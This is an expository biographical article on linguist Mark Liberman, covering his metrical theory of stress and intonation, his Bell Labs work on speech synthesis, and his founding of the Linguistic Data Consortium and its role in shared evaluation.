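# Mark Liberman: his career in linguistics, speech technology and shared language data

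## Who is Mark Liberman, and what did he discover about stress and intonation?

Mark Liberman is an American linguist who works on the sounds of speech and on processing language by computer. He studied linguistics and applied mathematics at Harvard from 1965 to 1969, though his published CV lists no degree from there. After serving in the US Army from 1969 to 1972, he went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he took a master's degree in 1972 and a doctorate in 1975. He worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories, the telephone company's research arm, from 1975 to 1990 and headed its linguistics research department for the last three years. He moved to the University of Pennsylvania in 1990 as Trustee Professor of Phonetics and has been Christopher H. Browne Distinguished Professor of Linguistics there since 2010. In 1992 he founded the Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC), which creates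 and distributes language data, and he has directed it since. He also co-founded the blog Language Log. He is a fellow of the American Association for the Advancement of Science and of the Linguistic Society of America.

Liberman's professorship was in phonetics, the study of speech sounds as physical events: how speakers make them, what they look like in a recording, and how listeners hear them. Much of his later career went into corpora, which are collections of recorded speech or text prepared for study or for building technology. But he first made his name in phonology, the study of how a language organises its sounds into a system, with a theory of stress and intonation. Stress is the greater prominence of some syllables or words relative to others, like that of the first syllable in "Pamela". Intonation is the way a person says a sentence, above all its pattern of pitch, as distinct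 from its words.

Stress is harder to measure than that definition suggests. Stressed syllables tend to carry pitch movements and to be longer and louder, as Kager (1995) notes in *The Metrical Theory of Word Stress*. But *Diagnosing Stress Patterns* reviews the experimental work and reports that no single physical measure has been found that tracks degrees of stress. So linguists have to test theories of stress indirectly, often by asking native speakers which pronunciations sound right. Most of the evidence for and against Liberman's theory is of this kind.

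### One phrase, two stresses, several tunes

Liberman came to intonation from syntax and semantics, the studies of sentence structure and meaning. Linguists in those fields argue from example sentences, and he was frustrated that saying an example differently could change its value as evidence. In his doctoral thesis, *The Intonational System of English* (Liberman, 1975), he tried to build a theory of intonation from first principles.

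His opening example is the phrase "English teacher", which normally means a teacher of English when the main stress is on "English", but means a teacher who is English when the main stress is on "teacher". Linguists already explained this by analyzing the first as a compound of two nouns and the second as an adjective followed by a noun, with a separate English stress rule for each. Liberman defended that explanation against published objections.

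The harder problem is that a speaker can say the second version, "a teacher who is English", with several different tunes. Liberman gives four. One is a neutral statement, and another is the usual tune of a yes/no question. A third expresses incredulity, which Liberman illustrates with an Anglophobic anti-intellectual who has just learned that his daughter will marry a British teacher. The fourth suggests that the answer is obvious. All four have the same words, stress and literal meaning, so marking the stress does not distinguish them. In 1975, linguists had workable notations for stress but no generally accepted one for tunes.

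### Fitting a tune to words

Liberman's main idea was that the tune is a structure completely separate in origin from the words, which he called the text. Will Leben, John Goldsmith and others had also argued, from African tone languages, that tones exist independently of the vowels and consonants that carry them. Goldsmith's model linked each tone directly to a piece of the text. Liberman instead linked them through a third structure, a metrical pattern of strong and weak positions. The tune and the text each have such a pattern, and they line up where their patterns match.

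He showed this first on the vocative chant, the sing-song tune that English speakers use to call someone who is out of sight. (Leben had already described it.) It has an optional low note, then a high note, then a middle note a minor third below the high one. Speakers distribute these notes over names in a regular way:

| Name | Low | High | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alonzo | A- | -lon- | -zo |
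| Pamela | none | Pame- | -la |
| Abernathy | none | Aber- | -nathy |
| McDuff | Mc- | -Du- | -uff |
| John | none | Jo- | -ohn |

The high note begins on the main stress, and the low note covers any syllables before that stress. The middle note begins on a later secondary stress if there is one, as in "Abernathy", and otherwise goes on the last syllable, as in "Pamela". If nothing follows the main stress, the speaker splits the stressed syllable in two.

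Liberman wanted these facts to follow from something more basic. He drew the metrical pattern as a metrical tree, a branching diagram that marks one member of each pair of units as strong (s) and the other as weak (w). Every branching is a pair, and every pair has exactly one strong member. The last two syllables of "Pamela" are both unstressed, so they cannot form a pair with each other. Only one tree remains:

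```
   Text                Tune

    /\                  /\
   s  w                s  w
  /\   \               |  |
 s  w   \            high middle
 Pa me   la
```

Notes are assigned to syllables by matching the tune's tree to the text's tree. In "Pamela", the high note goes to the group "Pame-" and the middle note to "-la". A note that goes to a group of syllables attaches to the syllable reached by following only strong branches, here "Pa-", and then spreads to the next syllable. In "Abernathy", the middle note goes to the group "-nathy", whose strong syllable is "-na-". The same procedure therefore puts the middle note on the secondary stress in "Abernathy" and on the last syllable in "Pamela".

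This is the neatest result in the thesis, though it depends on the assumption that all branching is in pairs. Liberman adopted that assumption because it was the most restrictive one available, and he took the success with "Pamela" as confirmation. He conceded that chants are perhaps as close to music as to speech, but argued that both involve fitting a given melody to a given string of words, and that even people with no ear for music can do this with these chants. Later chapters extend the method to ordinary speech, where the notes are much harder to identify.

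### From numbers to trees

Liberman also applied metrical trees to stress. He says in his thesis that he worked out much of his new treatment of English stress rules with the linguist Alan Prince, and that it would never have appeared without Prince's help. The two published the developed version in 1977 as "On Stress and Linguistic Rhythm", an 88-page article in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. It became a founding work of metrical phonology, the theory that stress is a relation between units in a structure rather than a property of single vowels.

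It challenged the theory of Noam Chomsky and Morris Halle, whose 1968 book *The Sound Pattern of English* treated stress as a number on each vowel, with 1 for the strongest. (Halle supervised Liberman's thesis and Chomsky sat on the committee.) Liberman works through the phrase "Madison Avenue address". Each word starts with a 1. The stress rule for phrases applies first to the inner phrase, "Madison Avenue", and gives a new 1 to its last word. By a general convention, every other stress in that phrase then drops by one step, so "Madison" becomes 2. The rule next applies to the whole phrase, so "address" gets the 1, "Avenue" drops to 2 and "Madison" drops to 3.

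The rule gives the correct result, 3-2-1, only if it is applied to the smallest phrase first and then to successively larger ones, a procedure linguists call the cycle. Applying the rule to the whole phrase at once gives 2-2-1, which no longer distinguishes the stress on "Madison" from the stress on "Avenue".

With trees, phrases need only one rule, which makes the right-hand member of each phrase strong. "Avenue" is then strong relative to "Madison", and "address" is strong relative to "Madison Avenue". Because "strong" only means stronger than a partner, the branches can be labeled in any order, and the convention about lowering numbers is unnecessary. Compounds need a second rule, which makes the left-hand member strong if the right-hand member is a single word. This rule puts the main stress on "English" in "English teacher" when the phrase means a teacher of English. It also correctly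 puts the main stress on "law" in "law degree requirement changes" and on "finance" in "community center finance committee".

The gain in simplicity is hard to dispute for phrases and compounds, but Liberman was much more tentative about stress within single words. He had to add special provisions for particular endings and prefixes, and he concluded only provisionally that the cycle was unnecessary for words.

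### "Thirteen men", step by step

The theory's best-known application is to stress that moves within a word. Said alone, "thirteen" has its main stress on "-teen". In "thirteen men", the word's stronger stress usually shifts to "thir-". In the numbered system, the rule for this had to swap two numbers, turning 4-2-1 into 2-4-1, and needed extra conditions to keep it from applying where speakers do not shift the stress. In a tree, the rule only has to reverse a single pair.

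Liberman and Prince used a second diagram, the metrical grid, to explain when speakers make the shift. The grid shows the rhythm of a phrase as columns of marks over the syllables, with taller columns for more prominent syllables. Hayes (1984), in *The Phonology of Rhythm in English*, restates their rules explicitly enough to apply them to the example.

Start with the tree. "Thirteen" is weak-strong, and the phrase as a whole is weak-strong too:

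```
        /\
       w  s
      /\   \
     w  s   \
  thir  teen  men
```

Now build the grid.

1. Give every syllable one mark.
2. Give the strongest syllable of each word a second mark. These are "-teen" and "men".
3. Add marks until the strongest syllable of every strong unit stands higher than the strongest syllable of its weak partner. "Men" has to stand higher than "-teen", so it gets a third mark.

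```
                x
         x      x
  x      x      x
 thir   teen   men
```

Look at the second row from the bottom. "-Teen" and "men" both have marks there, and on the row below no mark stands between them. That is the definition of a stress clash. The remedy, which Liberman and Prince called the Rhythm Rule, is to reverse the pair inside "thirteen" from weak-strong to strong-weak. Then build the grid again:

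```
                x
  x             x
  x      x      x
 thir   teen   men
```

The second-row marks are now on "thir-" and "men", with the mark for "-teen" between them on the row below, so the clash is gone. The rule applies only if the syllable that loses prominence is not the strongest in the phrase, which is why "thirteen" keeps its final stress when it stands alone. Stress also cannot move onto an unstressed syllable. "Applied math" has the same tree as "thirteen men", but speakers don't shift its stress because the first syllable of "applied" is unstressed.

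In the thesis, Liberman gave the grid a more ambitious purpose. He thought of the tree as organising events and the grid as organising time, as a musical time signature does, and he hoped to rescue the old idea that English is "stress-timed", with its stresses falling on a regular beat. Researchers who measured speech with instruments had mostly failed to find equal intervals between stresses. He answered that listeners can follow a beat through uneven timing, as an accompanist follows a singer who takes liberties. That may well be true, but it makes the claim very hard to refute by measurement. Later evidence gave it little support. Rebecca Dauer, whose 1983 study Hayes cites, found that the intervals between stresses were basically the same in English as in Spanish, Italian and Greek, languages that linguists had classed as timed by the syllable.

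### Objections, and what lasted

A purely relational theory cannot express the difference in stress between the noun "contest" and "tempest". Both are strong-weak, so they have identical trees, but the second syllable of "contest" keeps some stress and a full vowel, while that of "tempest" has neither. Liberman's thesis already dealt with this problem in "gymnast" and "modest" by marking each syllable as stressed or unstressed, in addition to the tree. He and Prince did the same in 1977, so the old stress feature survived in a reduced form. Kager recounts that other linguists removed it within a few years by adding the foot, a rhythmic unit with exactly one stressed syllable. This gives "contest" two feet and "tempest" one.

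Hayes accepted both trees and grids but objected that clash is the wrong trigger for the Rhythm Rule. The clash account correctly predicts that speakers readily shift the stress in "Mississippi legislature" and tend not to in "Mississippi legislation", where the secondary stress on "leg-" separates the two main ones. But "Mississippi Mabel" and "Minneapolis Mike" both contain a clash, and speakers shift the stress much less readily in the second. "Minneapolis connections" also contains a clash under the definition, although its main stresses are four syllables apart and speakers feel no particular pressure to change it.

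Hayes proposed that speakers prefer stresses about four syllables apart, and that they shift a stress when this brings the phrase closer to that spacing. In "Mississippi Mabel" the shift widens the gap from two syllables to four. In "Minneapolis Mike" it widens the gap from three to five, which is no closer to four. Both accounts predict the shift in "thirteen men", where the gap grows from one syllable to two.

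Hayes's account also has a flaw. It predicts a stress shift in "Montana governor" that speakers do not make, while the clash account correctly predicts no shift. Hayes attributed the error to the weak first syllable of words like "Montana" and admitted that he had no complete solution. He also called the judgements involved delicate, so neither side had very firm data. Still, he had shown that the 1977 rules miss part of the pattern.

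Others asked why the theory needed both trees and grids, since one could in principle read the stress of a phrase off either. Paul Kiparsky proposed in 1979 to use only trees. In 1983 Prince, who had developed the theory with Liberman six years earlier, argued for using only grids. Hayes defended keeping both because, he said, trees represent stress and grids represent rhythm. He pointed out that "sea-green soup" and "see green soup" have the same rhythm but different trees, because their words group differently.

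Later linguists kept the general idea and many of its parts. Hayes's *Metrical Stress Theory*, a survey of word stress across many languages, builds on the idea that stress is linguistic rhythm. Kager traces extrametricality, by which stress rules ignore certain material in a word, to the 1977 article and says that it became a cornerstone of the theory. Clash also remained in use in a simpler form despite Hayes's criticism, and Hyde (2009) lists a ban on adjacent stressed syllables among the field's familiar constraints. In the study of poetry, Kiparsky's *The Rhythmic Structure of English Verse* (1977), printed directly before Liberman and Prince's article in the same volume, revised his earlier rules for iambic pentameter to use Liberman's trees instead of numbers. Kiparsky still cites the 1977 article in a much later survey of metre, for the idea of a hierarchy of prominence. The article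 is also still used in teaching, and slides for a phonology course from MIT OpenCourseWare (2026) introduce stress through it.

The linguist Bob Ladd argues that later work focused on rhythm, although Liberman's more important insight was that the same structure also governs how a tune attaches to words. There is a good case for this view, since the clash rule had to be revised within a decade, while the account of "Pamela" and "Abernathy" explains the facts with very few assumptions. Liberman continued to work on tunes at Bell Laboratories, where he and Janet Pierrehumbert ran experiments on pitch.

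## What did he work on at Bell Labs?

Liberman joined Bell Labs as a member of technical staff and took charge of its Linguistics Research Department in 1987. A telephone company had obvious uses for machines that could produce and recognize speech, and designing them takes detailed knowledge of pronunciation. His publications from these years include work on syllable length, the pronunciation of spelled names, speech recognition, and text-to-speech (the conversion of written text into synthetic speech). Syrdal (1992) reports in *Development of a female voice for a concatenative synthesis text-to-speech system* that Bell Labs developed a female voice because telecommunication customers wanted one.

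### What stays the same when a speaker raises their voice

When people raise their voices, they usually also raise their pitch and spread the high and low points of the tune further apart. This complicates a theory like Liberman's, which describes a tune as a series of high and low notes, because a low note in a loud voice can be higher than a high note in a quiet one. In their 1984 chapter "Intonational Invariance under Changes in Pitch Range and Length", Liberman and Pierrehumbert looked for what stays constant when the pitch range changes.

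Dilley and Brown (2007) reprint a figure from the chapter that shows one falling tune at different degrees of emphasis. The tune keeps its shape even though its pitch range varies a great deal. Liberman and Pierrehumbert also studied lists of berries ("blueberries, bayberries, raspberries" and so on), in which each item has a lower pitch peak than the one before. They proposed that the peaks fall by a fixed proportion, so the steps get smaller as the list goes on. The last peak is lower than this rule predicts, and they treated the difference as a separate effect called final lowering.

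The proportion can't apply to the frequency itself. With a ratio of 0.6, peaks that started at 200 Hz would fall to 120, 72 and 43 Hz, and the last of these is too low for ordinary speech. The fall has to be towards some reference level above zero. Liberman, Schultz and colleagues (1992), in *The Phonetic Interpretation of Tone in Igbo*, give a formula of this kind. They wrote it after Liberman had moved to Pennsylvania, when they applied the method of the English experiments to a Nigerian language that uses pitch to distinguish words. Without a factor that concerns only low tones, it is:

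pitch = T + T × R × Dᴺ

T is the reference level, R stands for the speaker's pitch range in that utterance, D is a ratio below 1, and N counts the downward steps so far. The numbers below are illustrative, with T at 100 Hz and D at 0.6:

| Peak | Ordinary range (R = 1) | Wider range (R = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 Hz | 250 Hz |
| 2 | 160 Hz | 190 Hz |
| 3 | 136 Hz | 154 Hz |
| 4 | 121.6 Hz | 132.4 Hz |

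In both columns, each peak is 0.6 times as far above the 100 Hz reference level as the previous one. Without subtracting the reference level, the ratio isn't constant, and the second peak is 80% of the first in the ordinary range and 76% in the wider one.

For the Igbo experiment, a 45-year-old man read 13 two-syllable words as if to someone beside him, someone across a broad table, and someone about 10 metres away. He read each word five times for each distance, which gave 195 recordings. Across the three levels of voice, the pitch at comparable points in the same tone differed by up to about an octave, several times the difference between a high and a low tone at any one level.

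The relation between the two syllables was much steadier. In words with two high tones, the second was about as high as the first whether the man spoke quietly or loudly. In words with two low tones, the second usually fell. With the values that Liberman and colleagues fitted, a low-low word that starts at 200 Hz drops to about 134 Hz, while a high-high word that starts there stays level. A listener could therefore tell the two kinds of word apart without working out how far the speaker had raised his voice. Formulas that only multiplied, without adding a reference level, clearly failed to fit the pattern. Liberman and colleagues thought that this cast doubt on the common practice of plotting speech melody in semitones, since a semitone is a ratio between raw frequencies. But the data came from a single speaker, and they called the study preliminary.

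The English work quickly influenced research on intonation. In *Automatic Recognition of Intonation Patterns*, Pierrehumbert (1983) wrote that the experiments supported the assumptions of her own theory of intonation, which she was using to make a computer identify tunes from recorded pitch. In *Synthesising British English Intonation Using Tonetic Stress Marks*, Williams and Alderson of IBM's research centre in Britain called her and Liberman's approach a popular way to synthesise intonation, although they preferred to base their own rules on a British tradition of describing tunes. Pitch range and tune may be less separate than the 1984 chapter suggests. Dilley and Brown investigated when a difference in pitch range might distinguish one English tune from another.

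### Turning text into speech

A text-to-speech system of the 1980s divided the text into phrases and words, found a pronunciation for each word, assigned stress, timing and pitch, and then produced the sound. Liberman worked on nearly all of these steps, almost always with colleagues.

A program could find a word's pronunciation by looking it up in a dictionary or working it out from the spelling. Kenneth Church, another Bell Labs researcher, explained in 1986 that most systems did both because dictionaries lack many words, especially names, and spelling rules fail on irregular words, which are very common in English. His colleague Cecil Coker found a better way to handle missing words by guessing from similar words in the dictionary. For example, a program with "Trotsky" in its dictionary can pronounce "Plotsky" by rhyme, and it can split a missing compound into two words that the dictionary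 contains. In *Questions about Connectionist Models of Natural Language* (1986), Liberman reported that Coker's program handled more than 99% of the words in random text, although only about 80% were in its dictionary. Liberman, Church and Coker described the method in a 1990 paper on "morphology and rhyming" (morphology is the structure of words). The patent, *Method and apparatus for speech processing using morphology and rhyming* (1994), lists only Church and Coker as inventors.

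The next problem was which word to stress in expressions like "dog house" and "rice pudding". Existing systems always stressed the last word, which is right for "rice pudding" but wrong for "dog house". Liberman's earlier theory had one rule for compounds and another for phrases, but a program that finds two nouns in a row can't determine which rule applies. English speakers stress the first word of "morning sickness" but the second word of "morning prayers". They stress "Wall" in "Wall Street" but "Avenue" in "Madison Avenue".

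Liberman and Richard Sproat wrote a program for this, which they described in *Toward Treating English Nominals Correctly* (1987). It first checked a list of about 7,000 expressions with stress on the left. If the expression was not there, the program added up the weights for left or right stress from all the patterns that fitted it. "Kitchen towel" consists of two nouns, which slightly favours the left, but "kitchen" also gives the location of the towel, which favours the right, so the program stressed "towel". Stress also depends on grammar. "Dog catcher" has its stress on the left because someone catches the dog, while "woman swimmer" has it on the right because the woman does the swimming. For longer expressions, the program built a metrical grid and applied the Rhythm Rule, which moves the stress of "City Hall" to "City" in "City Hall parking lot".

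Sproat and Liberman tested the program on 200 two-word expressions from the company newspaper, *Bell Labs News*:

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Always stress the second word | 45% |
| Stress the first word if both are nouns | 66% |
| Sproat and Liberman's program | 80% |

They had not prepared the program for this material, so the test was fair, though small. About 30 of the roughly 40 errors occurred because the program had too little information about the words. It had none about chemical terms, for example, and got "gallium arsenide" wrong. They guessed that more patterns and more information about words could bring 90–95% accuracy. The program also had to be given the structure of longer expressions, which a practical system would have needed to work out itself.

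This work also exposed a weak point in the theory. According to *The English Compound Stress Myth*, the rule that Liberman and Prince stated in 1977 rules out compounds with stress on the right, so "apple pie" has to be a phrase. Sproat and Liberman similarly did not class "steel bar" and "rubber boots" as true compounds. This preserves the rule, but a program can't apply it until it knows whether an expression is a compound or a phrase. They accepted that this depends on meaning and on the particular words involved, which is why they needed the list of 7,000 exceptions.

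Meaning was a problem for pitch too. In 1974 Liberman and Ivan Sag had described a tune that speakers can use to contradict someone, but a machine could not identify a sentence as a contradiction. Pierrehumbert's 1981 article *Synthesizing Intonation* explains that designers therefore settled for a single neutral intonation. In *Synthesis by rule of English intonation patterns* (1984), Anderson, Pierrehumbert and Liberman worked on rules that could generate more varied tunes, and Bell Labs put Pierrehumbert's model into its text-to-speech system. The three researchers wanted synthetic speech to sound more natural and lively, but they said their main goal was a theory of how intonation varies, so the synthesiser was partly a way of testing linguistics.

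The last stage produced the sound by joining short pieces of recorded speech. Joseph Olive had been developing this technique at Bell Labs, and he and Liberman published a set of such pieces in 1979. Olive's *Speech synthesis from phonemic transcription* (1978) described a program that turned a phonetic transcription with stress and timing into a speech wave. Its units were dyads, also called diphones, each of which contains the transition from one speech sound to the next. In the word "bob", an example from Acoustics Today (2022), the sound changes quickly at the borders between the vowel and the consonants but is fairly stable in the middle of each, so the middle is the best place to cut and join.

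This assumes that the middle of a vowel sounds the same whatever comes before and after it, which is only roughly true. In *Anticipatory coarticulation in dyads* (1977), Olive, Nakatani and Bachenko tested how far neighbouring sounds affected the units. A larger stock of recordings can capture more of this variation. Olive and Liberman's 1985 system had 1,000 units, according to Syrdal, and Olive's later inventory had 2,500 of varying size. Modern neural systems learn from recordings to generate the sound and need much less explicit linguistic knowledge, as the 2025 review *Audio Deepfake Detection* notes.

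### From hand-written rules to statistics

Sproat and Liberman had set the weights in their stress program by hand and planned to replace them with the results of a statistical survey. Many researchers were starting to consider similar approaches. In 1986, Liberman moderated a public discussion of connectionist models, some of which could learn from examples. These networks of simple connected units are the ancestors of today's neural networks.

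Liberman was interested in them partly because they blur the line between a rule, a memory and an analogy. Although he had made his name with an elegant set of rules, he thought this might mean giving up on deeper generalisations for some parts of language, in return for "the immense relief of not looking for perfectly regular rules that aren't there".

He was more critical of the results so far. The best-known example was NETtalk, Terrence Sejnowski's network for pronouncing English text. After training on 1,000 words, it got about 80% of the letters right in a set of 20,000 words. Using an average of 7.4 letters per word, Liberman calculated that only about 19% of whole words were correct (0.8 to the power of 7.4). More training raised the score for letters to 92%, which gave about 54% for words. His calculation treats the errors as independent. If they were concentrated in difficult words,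 the true word scores would be somewhat higher, though probably still far below those of Coker's program.

Liberman also pointed out that the training data matched each letter to its sound, which made the network's task easier. He guessed that a simple statistical model of letter sequences would do better with the same data. But he found the possibilities exciting and asked whether NETtalk did badly only because it was small. He also wanted to know whether a system could learn from examples the forms and meanings of words for a large part of a language, and how big a network that would take.

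In 1991, in *The Trend towards Statistical Models in Natural Language Processing*, Liberman observed that computational studies of large bodies of text and speech had grown in number and sophistication over the past few years. The uses he listed ranged from dictionary-making and the history of languages to machine translation and spelling correction. Speech recognition had led the move to statistical models. A recogniser has to work out from a noisy signal what the speaker most likely said, so the task inherently involves probability. Brill and Mooney trace the spread of statistics through language processing largely to speech research at IBM in the 1980s.

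Critics doubted that statistics would be enough. Wilks (1993) compared statistical translation to connectionism, since both were old theories that people thought they had put away. He conceded that IBM's statistical translation system had done better than many sceptics expected, but it had still not equalled SYSTRAN, an older system, and IBM's developers were adding other methods to the statistics. Later statistical and neural systems did overtake hand-built translation, which weakened this objection. Church, whose 1988 paper helped begin the shift to statistics, made a different complaint in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011), arguing that the field had gone too far towards empiricism.

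Wilks also saw that the new methods were expensive because someone had to collect the data, but he credited the IBM group with reminding everyone that the field needed large amounts of it. Liberman had reached the same conclusion while still at Bell Labs, where he became involved in the Data Collection Initiative of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

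## Why was the Linguistic Data Consortium founded, and what did it change?

In the 1980s, researchers who worked with large bodies of text had no large shared collection. A group could train a program on its own company's documents and report a good score, but outsiders couldn't check the result or try a rival program on the same documents. In *Text on Tap*, a short 1989 paper, Liberman wrote that this lack of shared text had severely hampered research.

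### A collection run by volunteers

The Association for Computational Linguistics set up the Data Collection Initiative in February 1989. Liberman chaired its committee of 16, whose members came from universities, companies such as IBM and Xerox, and the US Department of Justice. They had no funding, so they did most of their business by email and telephone and paid for tapes themselves.

Their terms dealt with copyright in a way owners could accept. Researchers got copies of a text at cost, without royalties, and the owner kept all other rights to it. Each researcher signed an agreement not to redistribute the text or make direct commercial use of it. But a company could sell what it had derived from the text, such as statistical tables or grammar rules, which presumably made the scheme more attractive to firms like IBM and AT&T.

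Within eight months the committee had collected several hundred million words. About 300 million came from Canadian parliamentary debates, and another 25 to 50 million came from the *Wall Street Journal*. The collection also included 5 million words of radiologists' reports, and transcripts from the inquiry into the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. Geoffrey Pullum, with whom Liberman later started Language Log, gave some university policy manuals and memos. Liberman admitted that the collection was unbalanced. It had no business letters, tabloid newspapers, film scripts or poetry.

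Even with permission, texts could take a lot of work to prepare. The Library of America, which publishes American classics, provided its books on tapes with an undocumented format that Liberman had to decipher. He removed the file numbers that interrupted the text, which took up four of every 514 bytes. The chapters were out of order, and parts of different books could be mixed together. After several more steps he had "merely an ordinary unpleasant typographer's tape", with typesetting codes scattered through *Tom Sawyer*. A cleaned-up version replaced these codes with standard labels for titles, paragraphs and sentences. Once one person had prepared a tape like this, every other group could use the result instead of repeating the work.

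In the notes to the first release, ACL/DCI (1991) invited researchers to contribute any improved versions of the material and named Liberman as the contact. The University of Hamburg describes the disc as 620 megabytes of text. It held three years of the *Wall Street Journal*, a dictionary, scientific abstracts and samples from the Penn Treebank, a University of Pennsylvania project that labelled sentences with their grammatical structure. It did not include the Canadian debates. Liberman had already warned in 1989 that the work was becoming too large for volunteers alone.

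### The call from DARPA

Charles Wayne, who managed language research at DARPA, the US defence research agency, issued a call for proposals to host a consortium that would acquire, preserve and distribute corpora. Liberman had by then moved to Penn and wrote the university's proposal, which won against several others, according to the Linguistic Data Consortium's *LDC Overview*. The Treebank and his work on the volunteer collection counted in Penn's favour. DARPA provided the seed funding in 1992, and the National Science Foundation later added a grant.

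The LDC started with corpora that government and private donors already had. Three of them became especially well known:

- **TIMIT** contains recordings of Americans reading sentences aloud, with the position of each speech sound marked.
- **ATIS**, short for Airline Travel Information System, contains spoken requests for information about flights.
- **Switchboard** contains telephone conversations, which are harder for a computer to transcribe than read sentences because speakers hesitate and talk over each other.

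### The common task method

DARPA wanted shared data largely because of the way it had begun to run research. Earlier work on speech and translation had disappointed its sponsors. John Pierce, a prominent research manager at Bell Labs, wrote that a typical project in the field was "an experience, not an experiment", because nobody learned anything definite from it. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, credit Wayne with restarting the funding in the mid-1980s by insisting on evaluation, and say that no other kind of programme could have got money in America at the time. (Wayne became a programme manager at DARPA only in 1988, so the date may be slightly early.)

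The approach became known as the common task method. Liberman (2018), in *Language resources, intelligence, and community*, sets out its parts, which fit together like this:

1. The organisers consult researchers, define a task in detail and publish a plan for evaluating it.
2. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a neutral government agency, writes a program that scores the results automatically, and publishes it at the start.
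3. Every group receives the same training data and the same practice test.
4. The organisers keep back another set of test data, and all groups run their systems on it at fixed times.
5. The groups then meet, and each explains its methods to the sponsor and to its competitors.

For speech recognition, the usual score is the word error rate. The program lines up the computer's transcript with a correct one, called the reference, and counts the substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I). It then divides the total by the number of words in the reference (N), a formula that appears in the survey by Cole, Mariani and colleagues (1997):

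word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose that a traveller asks for a flight:

```
Reference:  I would like a morning flight from Boston to Denver
Computer:   I would like - morning flight from Austin to Denver
```

The computer left out "a" and replaced "Boston" with "Austin". That is one deletion and one substitution in ten words, so the word error rate is 20%. Both mistakes count equally, although only the second would send the traveller to the wrong airport.

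Many researchers disliked the method at first. Liberman recalls a complaint that the constant tests were like being back in first grade. But the public scoring program let researchers try a change and see at once whether it helped, and people who had objected to two tests a year began to test themselves every hour. They could also learn from each other's methods, which made the meetings so valuable that some groups took part without any funding. Liberman argues that the tests also favoured statistical methods, which need a lot of training data, and so made shared corpora even more valuable.

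In the mid-1990s, speech researchers reported that error rates were halving about every two years. Liberman and Wayne assessed progress over a longer period in their article "Human Language Technology". The article's summary in AI Magazine (2020) credits ten DARPA programmes over 40 years with the core technology behind automatic transcription and translation. It lists the common task method as one cause, along with clear targets, steady funding, larger data sets and faster computers. Because these all arrived together, it is hard to say how much the method contributed by itself. Liberman and Wayne had also both taken part in the programmes they were assessing, and Wayne had run some of them.

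### Getting good at the test

A group that competes for a score may learn to do well on the test without getting better at the real task. Keeping the test data secret only partly solves this problem, by stopping people from memorising the answers.

Church and Liberman (2021), in *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, give a good example. WordNet is a database that links words with related meanings. In one popular test, the organisers divide its links at random, give some to the program as training data, and ask it to predict the rest. Suppose the training data links "car" to "auto" and "auto" to "automobile". Synonyms of the same word are usually synonyms of each other, so "car" and "automobile" should be linked too. If that link isn't in the training data, it is probably in the test. A program can score very well by this kind of elimination, which Church and Liberman compare to counting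 cards in bridge. They doubt that such a program would be much use for adding new words to WordNet.

They also concede that scores on shared tests are often too optimistic, because the training and test data usually come from the same source, while real users do things that nobody anticipated. They call the difference between test scores and real-world performance "Godfrey's Gap". They repeat Church's earlier complaint that the research literature is turning into "a giant leaderboard", with better numbers and less insight.

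They still want to keep shared tests. They think these tests helped neural networks, because many researchers had been slow to accept the idea, partly for lack of a way to tell whether it worked. They recommend testing the parts of a system as well as the whole, since no one can tell from the overall score which part to improve. This seems a reasonable answer to the complaint about insight, but it does less to close Godfrey's Gap, which would require test data that looks more like real use.

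### Fees, licences and new corpora

Organisations pay to join the LDC. In 1997, The Daily Pennsylvanian, Penn's student newspaper, reported that members paid either $2,000 or $20,000, depending on whether they were run for profit. Members included Carnegie Mellon University, MIT, AT&T and IBM.

Liberman told the newspaper that the LDC's most important function was being an intermediary for intellectual property rights. For example, if 100 laboratories each wanted text from ten publishers, separate deals would take 1,000 contracts. If the LDC signed one contract with each publisher and one with each laboratory, only 110 would be needed. A small university department would also have had little chance of getting a reply from a newspaper's lawyers.

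Non-members can license many corpora individually. The disc from the volunteer collection, for example, was free to 1993 members and costs others $250, according to the catalogue entry for the Linguistic Data Consortium's *ACL/DCI*. Companies, however, must be members to get a commercial licence for almost any LDC data, and non-members can't use the data even to test a commercial product, according to the Linguistic Data Consortium's *LDC September 2026 Newsletter* (2026). The LDC calls itself an open consortium in the sense that anyone can join, but its data is not generally free.

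At first the LDC mainly stored and distributed data that others had made, but it soon began to create its own corpora, often for sponsored research programmes. In 1997 it had three major funded projects. For one, staff travelled around the country to record volunteers on different kinds of telephone, while students in the Philadelphia office transcribed speech and typed in a Polish dictionary. Another corpus from this period, CALLHOME Mandarin Chinese, contains 120 telephone calls of up to 30 minutes between native speakers, who could talk about anything. Staff checked each call for features such as dialect, accent and recording quality. For sponsored programmes, the LDC also helps to design the tests, by helping to define the task and writing the annotation guidelines.

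### How large is the LDC?

The LDC has continued to grow. Cieri, Fiumara and colleagues (2020), a group of LDC staff that included Liberman, reported 96 new corpora between 2018 and the first part of 2020. But published figures for its total size disagree:

| Source | Size | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| Biography for Liberman's 2017 IEEE award | over 2,000 databases | 91 |
| News report of October 2026 | public catalogue of over 1,000 resources | more than 90 |

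The two figures must count different things, since the LDC is very unlikely to have lost half its data in nine years. Most likely, the smaller figure covers only "public" data sets, while the larger may include some that the LDC prepared for participants in sponsored programmes and never added to its catalogue. The count also depends on how the LDC groups its material. In 1996 the recordings and transcripts of CALLHOME Mandarin Chinese had separate catalogue numbers, but the 2026 edition combines them under one. Neither source defines what it counts, so these explanations are guesses.

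The award biography, *Mark Yoffe Liberman* on the engineering history site ETHW, also gives a better measure of use. The LDC had distributed more than 120,000 copies of its databases to over 3,600 organisations in more than 70 countries, an average of about 60 copies for each of its 2,000 databases.

The award was the James L. Flanagan Speech and Audio Processing Award of the IEEE, the international engineering society. According to the biography, the creation of the LDC was Liberman's main achievement and fuelled progress in speech recognition, machine translation and other fields. In 2010 he had received the Antonio Zampolli Prize, which the European Language Resources Association gives for contributions to language data and the evaluation of language technology. Zampolli, an Italian computational linguist, had served on Liberman's volunteer committee in 1989.

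### Measuring speech automatically

According to the IEEE biography, Liberman also helped create two tools. One detects which parts of a recording contain speech, and the LDC regularly uses it to make annotation cheaper and more accurate. The other is a forced aligner, a program that matches a transcript to a recording. It looks up the sounds of each word in a pronouncing dictionary, then finds the most likely place for each sound in the recording, keeping the sounds in order. This is much easier than speech recognition because the transcript already supplies the words.

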